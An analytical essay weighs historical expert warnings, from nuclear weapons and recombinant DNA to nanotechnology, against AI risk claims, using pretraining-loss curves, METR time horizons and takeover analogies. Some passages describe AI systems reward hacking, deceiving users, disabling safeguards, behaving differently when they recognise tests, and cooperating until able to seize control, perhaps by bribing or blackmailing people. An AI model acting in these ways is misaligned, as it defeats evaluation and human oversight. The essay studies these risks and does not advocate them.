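- In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the Earth a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting for a detonator.
- In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to release atomic energy eventually, but only after they had travelled to the moon.
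- Robert Millikan, who had won a Nobel Prize in physics, was convinced that the creator had made nature foolproof.
- In 1935 Joliot-Curie told his Nobel audience that scientists would learn to set off explosive chain reactions.
- In 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical use of nuclear energy seemed.

In 1936, less than three years before the discovery of fission, Bohr and Joliot-Curie disagreed, so someone who wanted to believe the experts would still have had to choose between them.

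### Nuclear warnings from 1942 to 1991

In June 1945, when the atomic bomb was nearly ready, some of the scientists who had helped build it urged the US government not to drop it on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

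The Franck Report was less accurate about the details. It said that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be possible in ten years, but the one that destroyed Nagasaki two months later was already about that powerful. By 1954 the United States had exploded one roughly 700 times as powerful. The report also predicted that rivals would catch up within eight to ten years, but in 1955 the United States still had many times more weapons than the Soviet Union. The sudden attack on American cities that was the report's main concern has not happened.

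In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. In a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus, he said he "didn't believe it from the first minute." Teller and two colleagues later wrote a fuller analysis that deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Even with those exaggerations, they found that hot air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it.

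People still quote odds for this catastrophe. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the writer Pearl Buck reported that the physicist Arthur Compton had approved the first test after calculating a chance of slightly less than one in three million. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all.

The novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow set the boldest deadline in a 1960 lecture, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He said that without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years. He called it a "certainty" that within ten years, some of those bombs would go off through accident, folly or madness.

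China tested a bomb in 1964, but no nuclear weapon exploded outside a test between Snow's forecast and 1970, and none has since. His forecast was conditional, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground. That is only a weak defence of the forecast, because China and France refused to join the agreement and the arms race continued, so most of the steps that were supposed to lead to disaster still took place.

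In 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, warned of a "nuclear winter". *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2024) describes their argument that burning cities would send sooty smoke into the stratosphere and dramatically cool large parts of the Earth. *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* (Smithsonian Magazine) quotes a related warning that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded." Sagan took the idea to the popular press about two months before the scientific paper appeared.

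*Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (Browne, 1990) reported that the five theorists had lowered their estimates. The revised figures were still alarming. Their review, *Climate and Smoke*, gave possible average cooling of 10 to 20°C on land beneath the smoke, and up to 20 to 40°C in the interiors of continents. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists remain divided. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn, how much smoke they would give off, and how people would respond.

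No nuclear war has tested the theory of nuclear winter, but the Kuwait oil fires tested a related forecast by Sagan. When Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in January 1991, he said on television that the effects would be very similar to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which led to a "year without a summer". Zimmer (1992) quotes him as saying that starvation seemed to be in the cards for South Asia. More than 600 wells burned, some of them for months. The sky darkened and temperatures fell around the Persian Gulf, but little of the smoke rose high enough to spread around the world, and the predicted harm to Asia did not occur, as Sagan later acknowledged. Because burning oil wells differ from burning cities, the failed forecast doesn't refute nuclear winter, but it does count against Sagan's judgment of how high smoke would rise, on which the theory also depends.

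### Spliced genes and tiny machines

Biologists gave a different kind of warning. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of how scientists handled the risk, describes how Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus into a common gut bacterium, but dropped the plan after a colleague raised concerns.

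In July 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking scientists to stop two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* lists them as giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics that their species did not already resist, and linking animal virus genes to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Scientists everywhere complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, decided that the research could resume under strict guidelines.

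Looking back after 20 years, Berg and Singer (1995) reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had carried out millions of experiments and nobody had documented any hazard to public health from the technology. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge that the fears of "Frankenstein-type microbes" were greatly overstated.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler raised a fear closer to those about AI in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves, and warned that they might spread faster than anyone could stop them and reduce all life to dust, a scenario known as "grey goo". Drexler gave no firm deadline, but in 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote that the enabling breakthrough was quite likely within 20 years. Nobody has built such a machine. In 2004 Drexler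 argued that manufacturing with molecular machines wouldn't require any that could copy themselves outside a controlled setting.

The table scores each warning separately on what would become possible, what harm would follow, and when.

| Warning | Capability or mechanism | Harm | Timing | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1934–39: atomic bombs, perhaps in a war with Germany | Right, after two wrong guesses about the element | Bombs destroyed two cities, but Germany never built one | Roughly right | Secrecy, which broke down in 1939 |
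| Teller, 1942: a bomb might ignite the atmosphere | Wrong | None | Due at the first explosion, in 1945 | Calculations before the test |
| Franck and colleagues, 1945: an arms race and surprise attacks | Right, but too cautious about the size of bombs | Arms race happened; surprise attack has not | Right about the first rival, too early about parity | Treaties, but only from the 1960s |
| Snow, 1960: bombs going off, unless tests stop | Right about China, doubtful about "several other states" | None | Wrong: the deadline passed in 1970 | Partial test ban in 1963 |
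| Sagan and colleagues, 1983: nuclear winter after a nuclear war | Disputed | Untested | No date | Research and public debate |
| Sagan, 1991: global cooling from Kuwait's oil fires | Wrong about how high the smoke would rise | Regional only | Wrong | Crews put out the fires by November |
| Berg and others, 1974: dangerous new microbes | Right that gene transfer would work; feared microbes did not appear | None documented | No date | Moratorium, then guidelines that were later relaxed |
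| Drexler, 1986, and Joy, 2000: self-replicating nanomachines | Not achieved | None | Joy's 20 years have passed | Some voluntary guidelines |

These experts did best at predicting what people would be able to build. They did worse at predicting harm, sometimes because they misjudged nature, as with the smoke from Kuwait, or people, as Snow did. Of the three parts of an AI risk claim, this record gives the most reason to trust AI researchers on whether capable AI will arrive, and less reason to trust them on whether catastrophe will follow.

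Seven warnings remain if we exclude nuclear winter, which nobody has tested. If only the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki counts as the predicted harm, one of the seven came true, and the rule of succession gives the next warning a 2/9 chance, or about 22%, of coming true. If the arms race also counts, the chance rises to 33%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise these two figures to about 85% and 91%.

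They are hard to apply to extinction, though, because none of the harms that occurred came close to it. Only the warnings about the atmosphere and the nanomachines were about something that could end all life without a war. Neither has come true, but two cases are too few to give a useful rate.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A successful warning can look like a false one, because people act on it and the harm never comes. Suppose 40 of 100 expert warnings describe real dangers, and precautions avert 30 of those. Harm then follows only 10 of the warnings. Someone who ignores the next warning because "only 10% come true" is rejecting precautions partly because earlier ones worked. The 40% matters more for deciding whether to respond at all.

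Nobody can observe the 40% directly, but cases where precautions failed or ended provide some evidence. Szilard's secrecy campaign broke down, governments started weapons programmes, and the danger proved real. With recombinant DNA, regulators relaxed the rules as researchers learned more, until most experiments were unregulated and some were taught in good high schools. If the original fears had been sound, harm should have become more common as the rules loosened, but it did not. This is strong evidence about the ordinary experiments that regulators freed, but weaker evidence about work with dangerous pathogens, which still worries some biologists.

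Warnings can also help to bring about what they describe. The Franck Report says that fear of a German bomb was the main reason American scientists pushed to develop nuclear weapons on such a large scale. Germany's programme turned out to be far behind and never produced a bomb, so the physicists' most influential warning helped to create the American bombs instead. Szilard's part in this was probably smaller than popular accounts suggest. MIRI reports that he and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but that the committee Roosevelt then set up does not appear to be the reason the American programme later sped up.

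Near misses are harder to score. In January 1961, weeks after Snow's lecture, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. If the bomb had a 50% chance of exploding, Snow was unlucky to be wrong, but if the chance was 0.1%, the incident gives his forecast little support. Some bombs did "go off" in a sense during the ten years his forecast covered. In crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosives inside American hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

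The harm may also still lie ahead, so Snow's failed prediction doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary. How much the quiet years count against a warning depends on how confident it was. If Snow's "certainty" meant a 99% chance within ten years, it implied a risk of about 37% a year and left a 1% chance of ten quiet years. A more cautious forecaster might have said 1% a year, which leaves a 90% chance. The quiet decade to 1970 therefore favours the cautious forecast by about 90 to 1. But a risk of 1% a year still left about an even chance of reaching the end of 2026 without an explosion, so the absence of one is barely evidence against that forecast.

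All of these warnings are also famous, so they are a poor sample. People remember Szilard because he was right, and Asilomar because scientists agreed to stop. Dull false alarms and unheeded warnings are easier to forget, so it would be hard even to count false alarms against ignored dangers, as Alexander demands. The survey by Badash and colleagues comes closer to such a count because it includes forecasts from both sides, but it covers only one technology, which worked.

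### Clarke and Eddy's search for Cassandras

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy, a former diplomat, tried to identify what distinguishes a sound warning in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They studied cases in which someone foresaw a disaster and those in charge ignored them. Ivor van Heerden, for example, warned that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, and Harry Markopolos told regulators that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. Clarke and Eddy call such people Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

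They used these cases to derive a "Cassandra coefficient", a set of questions about the warning, the person giving it, the decision-makers and the critics. Their typical Cassandra is a proven expert who reasons from data and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. Decision-makers tend to dismiss the warning because nothing like the predicted event has happened before, it sounds outlandish, or nobody clearly has the job of dealing with it.

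This is useful advice for officials who dismiss people too quickly, but Clarke and Eddy chose their main cases after the disasters had happened. They could therefore estimate how often people who were right had these traits, but not how often people who were wrong did. Telling sound warnings from false ones requires both rates. Suppose 90% of sound warnings fit the profile. If 60% of false ones do too, a good fit has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises a 10% prior probability that a warning is sound to about 14%. If only 9% of false warnings fit, the ratio is 10 and the same prior rises to about 53%.

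Meredith Whitney, a financial analyst and one of their Cassandras, correctly warned in 2007 that the bank Citigroup was in trouble. In December 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and other local governments, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, within about a year, but they did not happen. She used much the same methods both times, so a profile of her could hardly have distinguished the sound warning from the false one.

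The second part of *Warnings* avoids this weakness by assessing dangers whose outcome was still unknown, including pandemics, nuclear winter and AI. The pandemic warning came true within three years, which counts in the book's favour, though many other people had predicted a pandemic.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Critics say that people worried about AI have already lost their credibility. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose has described a "crying wolf problem", in which people discount the warnings because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world. The criticism is strongest when someone predicted a disaster by a specific date, or from a specific system, and it did not happen.

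At least one prominent figure has wrongly predicted doom from a new technology. Around 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then about 20 and later became one of the best-known voices on AI risk, guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest. He thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. He has since disowned his writing from that period, and the technology he feared was not AI, but the failed prediction is still a reason for caution about his judgment of timing.

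The examples that critics usually cite are not failed predictions of catastrophe. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to produce misinformation and other harmful text. It released the full model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have been too cautious, but OpenAI had not warned that GPT-2 could cause extinction. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 and gave no date for a catastrophe.

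Calls for regulation are harder to assess because they aren't predictions, and someone can support a rule because of a small risk. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed strict controls for AI models trained with as few as 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations. Companies had already released models above that threshold, and no disaster had followed. Even as a precaution, a threshold that low suggests more worry about those models than events have justified.

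In 2023 Hinton said that AI smarter than people would emerge in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his prediction wrong before 2043. Other warnings are conditional, such as the claim that superintelligence will kill everyone if developers build it before they know how to control it. Harmless chatbots are little evidence against this claim, because the condition hasn't been met. But years without a disaster can't refute a conditional warning that has no date, so critics are right to ask what evidence would count against it.

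Price offers a reason to expect many false alarms even from careful experts. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before someone should raise it. Emergency rooms likewise examine large numbers of patients with chest pain to miss as few heart attacks as possible. If experts speak up whenever they see a 5% chance of catastrophe, about 19 in 20 of the catastrophes they warn about won't happen, even if they judge every risk perfectly. A poor hit rate would discredit only people who claimed to be nearly certain, as Snow did and as some people who warn about AI do.

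Price also considers the objection that such a low bar would let any sufficiently terrifying story block anything. He answers that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Many are, but this answer relies on the experts' numbers, and in the historical cases experts were least reliable when predicting harm.

### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

Skeptics can object that nuclear physicists had a tested theory. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had measured between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission, enough for a chain reaction if few of them escaped. Physicists used the same knowledge to rule out, before anyone exploded a bomb, that it would ignite the atmosphere. AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating whether a given system will escape human control. Their estimates depend much more on judgment, as Snow's mistaken estimate did.

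This objection is weaker against Szilard's early work. From 1934 to 1938 he had a general mechanism for a chain reaction but no suitable element, and several of his ideas were wrong, yet he was still right to worry. AI researchers have one advantage over him, which is that they can experiment on existing systems, whereas he had no chain reaction to study.

Builders' motives differ too. Critics argue that talk of all-powerful AI helps technology companies attract investment, whereas Franck and colleagues had no such commercial interest. But that interest doesn't easily explain why some scientists call for a halt to their own field's most advanced work. Ord (2022) adds that companies, rather than competing national programmes, may develop advanced AI. He recommends using the history of the bomb as a source of warnings about possible dangers, but not as a detailed guide to AI.

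People who worry about AI also object to the comparison, because nuclear weapons don't pursue goals. The disasters that Snow feared required someone to make a mistake or give an order, and Cold War leaders could deter each other because each wanted to survive. An AI system that pursued its own goals might act without an order and work around people's precautions. If so, the decades without nuclear war are much weaker evidence about whether people could control such a system than about how they handle dangerous weapons.

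## The comparison with measured trends

Some people who worry about AI think they have measurements to support their claims, as physicists did in 1939 when they could count the neutrons that fission released. Developers and outside evaluators have tracked AI systems for years, and the results follow fairly regular curves. On this view, an AI risk claim belongs with other extrapolations of measured quantities and deserves about as much confidence as those extrapolations have deserved, however apocalyptic it sounds. People wouldn't put an astronomer's announcement that a huge asteroid will hit the Earth in the same class as William Miller's prediction, even though both predict the end of the world.

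### Asteroids and climate

Asteroids are the model case for estimating a risk from measured trends. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain how researchers can estimate the risk of an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, even though nobody has observed one. People have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises. Researchers extend that relationship to larger impacts and separately estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe.

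Suppose that impacts of at least one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) happen four times a year, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer. An impact of 100 million kilotons is eight tenfold steps up, so the yearly rate is

4 / 8<sup>8</sup> ≈ 1 in 4.2 million,

or about 1 in 42,000 per century. The method works because a large impact is the same kind of event as a small one and obeys the same physics. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it carries over to AI, where the main unknowns are technological progress and governance. Some researchers have estimated how much computation AGI would need from guesses about the human brain, but those guesses are far shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and they have no bearing on whether people would keep control.

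Climate projections are less tidy because they depend on human behavior as well as physics. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religious studies, accepts climate scientists' warnings but compares AI researchers' warnings to those of evangelical Christians. It cites a review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All 17 correctly projected warming, and 10 matched the rate later observed. The rule of succession would give the next such model a 95% chance of getting the direction right and a 58% chance of getting the rate right. The models share much of their physics, so they aren't 17 independent trials, but their record is still far better than that of the prophets or most of the futurists.

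The essay objects that AI researchers have neither a concrete data set nor a history of accuracy, and that they expect a sudden break with the past, whereas climate scientists assume only that known causes will keep working. The complaint about data is now out of date. The comparison also makes the climate warnings look slightly better supported than they are, because the 17 models were right about temperature, which did not test any forecast of how many people would die or whether civilisation would survive. If AI researchers had equally good measurements of capability, they would be in a similar position, able to forecast capability reliably but its consequences with much less certainty.

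### Two thousand years of growth or two hundred

Using measured trends still requires choosing a reference class, because someone has to decide how far back the record should go. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about 200 years, with no sign of an explosion in the rich countries. Over several thousand years, however, growth has mostly accelerated. David Roodman fitted a model to that longer record in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky reports that the model implies explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, by some time between 2043 and 2065.

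A simplified calculation shows why the two records disagree. Say that over 2,000 years the economy doubled ten times while its growth rate rose from 0.1% to 3% a year, which is about five doublings. The growth rate then rises with the square root of the economy's size. In general, if growth is now *g* and rises with size to the power *b*, output becomes infinite after

1 / (*b* × *g*) years.

With *b* = 0.5 and *g* = 3%, the explosion is about 67 years away. Someone who looks only at the last 200 years sees no acceleration and would set *b* to zero, in which case the explosion never comes.

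| Record used | Assumption | Growth rate in 2086 | Size of the economy in 2086 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 200 years | Growth stays at 3% | 3% | about 6 times today's |
| Last 2,000 years | Growth rises with the square root of size | 30% | about 100 times today's |

Both rows start from the same economy and current growth rate. Roodman's dates are earlier because he fitted a full model to many data points, while the other row comes from a curve through two invented points.

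Output can't become infinite, so it must eventually fall below the long-run curve, and it may already have done so. Von Foerster's forecast of infinite population used the same type of curve, which the real population stopped following in the 1990s. The usual explanation for the earlier acceleration is a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and better ideas fed more people. The loop weakened as families grew richer and had fewer children. Karnofsky suggests that the last two centuries could be a "blip" that ends when technology restores the loop. That is plausible, but it justifies choosing the longer record by AI's expected effect on growth, which a skeptic disputes. Karnofsky does not use the projection as his main forecast.

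Davidson weighed both records in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* and concluded, in a passage Karnofsky quotes, that "the possibilities for long-run growth are wide open." He considered both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. That is enough to keep someone from ruling out transformative AI on economic grounds, but far too little to predict when it might arrive.

### Computation and pretraining loss

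The AI measurements cover years instead of centuries. The simplest is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. Raw totals understate progress, because developers also learn to get more from each operation. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At that rate, a given amount of computation goes almost three times as far each year. But computation is an input, so measuring it doesn't show what a model can do.

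*Pretraining loss* is closer to an output. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Evaluators then test it on text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each piece that came next. The penalty for each piece is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a prediction of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 and one of 90% gives 0.11. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average penalty. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published the company's loss curve in December 2026.

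OpenAI published its loss curve in November, covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If those are natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computation, would have suggested a slowdown.

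The sevenfold figure depends heavily on how flat the first line is. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

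gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow years and the fast months belong together. Loss fell by roughly 0.19 over four years, or 0.047 a year, which is about twice the earlier rate instead of seven times. A company can catch up only once, so anyone who extended the steep line into 2028 would be extrapolating from a temporary burst.

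Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports the opposite mismatch this year, with OpenAI's loss data breaking from their trend while two broad indices of capability stayed on theirs. METR researchers hypothesise that models may differ in how well they use additional output.

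Climate scientists can explain why a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but nobody has a comparable theory of which abilities appear in an AI model at a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted OpenAI's chart.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's own measure is easier to interpret. METR's staff estimate how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run AI agents on the same tasks. They fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people need. The *50% time horizon* is the time at which that chance is 50%.

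People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that agents usually finish them several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do every task a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

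When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

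These figures allow a small test of extrapolation. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed 24 hours, with an 80% chance of less than about 40. A model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by November the figure was around 40. Simple trend lines have beaten individual forecasters in other comparisons, but here Cotra's upward adjustment brought her closer than the trend, though her guess was still too low. One year of one trend is a tiny sample, and METR changed its tasks during that time. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that forecasts about AI always overestimate progress.

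The individual measurements are rough. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the others (METR, 2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters little for forecasting dates, since at the current pace an error of that size shifts a date by just over four months.

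A more awkward problem is that equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending AI time horizons from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

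A horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) is 50 times the current one, or 5.6 doublings away. If the trend continues, those doublings will take about 20 months at the recent pace or about 40 at the older one, which puts the date in mid-2028 or early 2030. Choosing the longer record reversed the economic forecast, but here it only delays the result, by less than two years.

The larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, and most of METR's older tasks were of that kind.

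*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to taking the projected horizons literally, but its effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. If the gap stayed at 40 times, real work would lag the benchmarks by 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks predicted. If that continues, the delay has no obvious limit. But four months is only about one doubling, which is very little time to establish a different growth rate.

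### Is AI speeding up its own progress?

A trend is harder to extrapolate if its slope can change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four capability metrics by how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

METR then examined Anthropic and found, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR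 found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, perhaps because each company got a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at a different time. Future data could distinguish the explanations. If AI's help is responsible, progress should speed up again as the models improve, whereas a single boost would leave the new trend line straight.

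Google DeepMind's experience favours the cautious side. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress. That needn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, since OpenAI and Anthropic also sped up at different times.

The measurements as a whole establish that capabilities are rising quickly. They don't yet establish that AI is the reason the rise has steepened.

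### From capability to loss of control

All of these curves measure what AI can do. Suppose that both of the forecasters who started with a 1.6% or so risk of catastrophe look at the curves and conclude that capable AI has a 90% chance of arriving. The one who already believed that stays at 1.6%, and the other rises to 14.4%. Better data on capability would leave them with estimates of catastrophe that differ by a factor of nine, though they started with the same one.

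Kaplan describes a plan from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under which companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Companies can measure loss, but nobody has published a comparable curve for that ability.

Evaluators can measure behaviour by giving a model opportunities to deceive its users or disable a safeguard, and counting how often it does so. METR's reviewers also check test runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent earns a good score without doing the task as intended. These results bear directly on the chance of catastrophe, because AI risk claims usually depend on capable systems sometimes working against the people who run them, and tests can show whether current systems ever do.

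Turning the results into a rate is much harder, partly because the tests have a reference class problem of their own. In November 2026 Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability, in work listed among METR's *Notes*. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 tests, the rule of succession puts the chance of misbehaviour in the next test at about 1 in 10,000. But if the model can recognise a test, that figure applies to situations that look like tests, and real use belongs to a different reference class.

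We could not work out the rate of catastrophe from the rate of misbehaviour alone, even if we could trust that rate. The method used for asteroids requires counts of events of many sizes and a reason to think that the large ones are bigger versions of the small ones. Going from an accident that kills one person to one that kills everyone takes almost ten tenfold increases in deaths. If accidents become 20 times rarer with each increase instead of 8 times, the estimated rate of the largest is nearly 10,000 times lower. Physics limits this kind of error for asteroids, but no theory limits it for AI.

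The small events might also be missing. A system that cooperated until it could take control would leave no series of minor takeovers to extrapolate from. But engineers can learn from minor failures how to prevent larger ones, whereas watching small asteroids burn up doesn't help anyone prevent a large impact. METR's (2025) plan for assessing the risk of losing control of AI therefore listed capability tests and extrapolation alongside evidence of real-world impacts and information requested from the companies.

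## Slow change or displacement: where skeptical and concerned forecasters start

There is no record of small AI takeovers to extrapolate from, so many people who worry about AI look at other kinds of takeover. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Spanish soldiers landed in Mexico in 1519, and by 1521 the Aztec Empire had fallen. In both cases, a more capable species or society arrived where a less capable one lived. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that forecasters who worried about AI tended to start from this class of events, while skeptical forecasters tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly.

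### The case for the comparison

Humans were able to wipe out other animals because they could plan, make tools and cooperate, not because they were stronger. Developers are trying to give AI systems the same abilities. Hunters wanted meat and later farmers wanted land, and neither needed to hate the animals. The argument therefore applies even to an AI that isn't hostile, as long as it is very capable and its aims compete with ours for the same resources.

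The comparison also gives worried people an answer to skeptics who rely on humanity's long survival. The giant ground sloths of the Americas had lived through several ice ages before people arrived, but that record came from a world without humans and was a poor guide to whether the sloths would survive alongside them.

The Aztec example is closer to AI in one respect, because the two sides differed in technology and organisation, which can change much faster than biology. People who use it imagine an official in 1519 who hears that strangers have landed on the coast in giant boats, and that some priests think a god may have returned. (Many historians think later writers invented the part about the god.) The official ignores the report because he knows the priests are usually wrong. He is right about the priests, but his empire still falls. He should have asked what usually happens when such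 strangers arrive, whatever the priests predicted.

### Ants, allies and survivors

The Spanish had some help that an AI would lack. They accidentally brought smallpox, which killed a large share of the Aztec population, and tens of thousands of the empire's local enemies fought beside them. An AI would not carry germs, but it could perhaps find allies. One of the forecasters Rosenberg and colleagues studied suggested that people might act for an AI willingly or because it bribed or blackmailed them. The animal cases have special causes too. Large mammals breed slowly, so even light hunting can wipe them out, and researchers still argue about how much a changing climate contributed to their extinction.

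Many species also survived. Skeptics in the study asked why an AI would kill everyone, since people mostly leave ants alone and don't try to hunt down every cockroach. One argued that an AI able to exterminate humanity would have little reason to fear it, while an AI weak enough to fear humanity would probably fail in the attempt. Another pointed out that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live at a subsistence level and might survive even if the rest of civilization collapsed.

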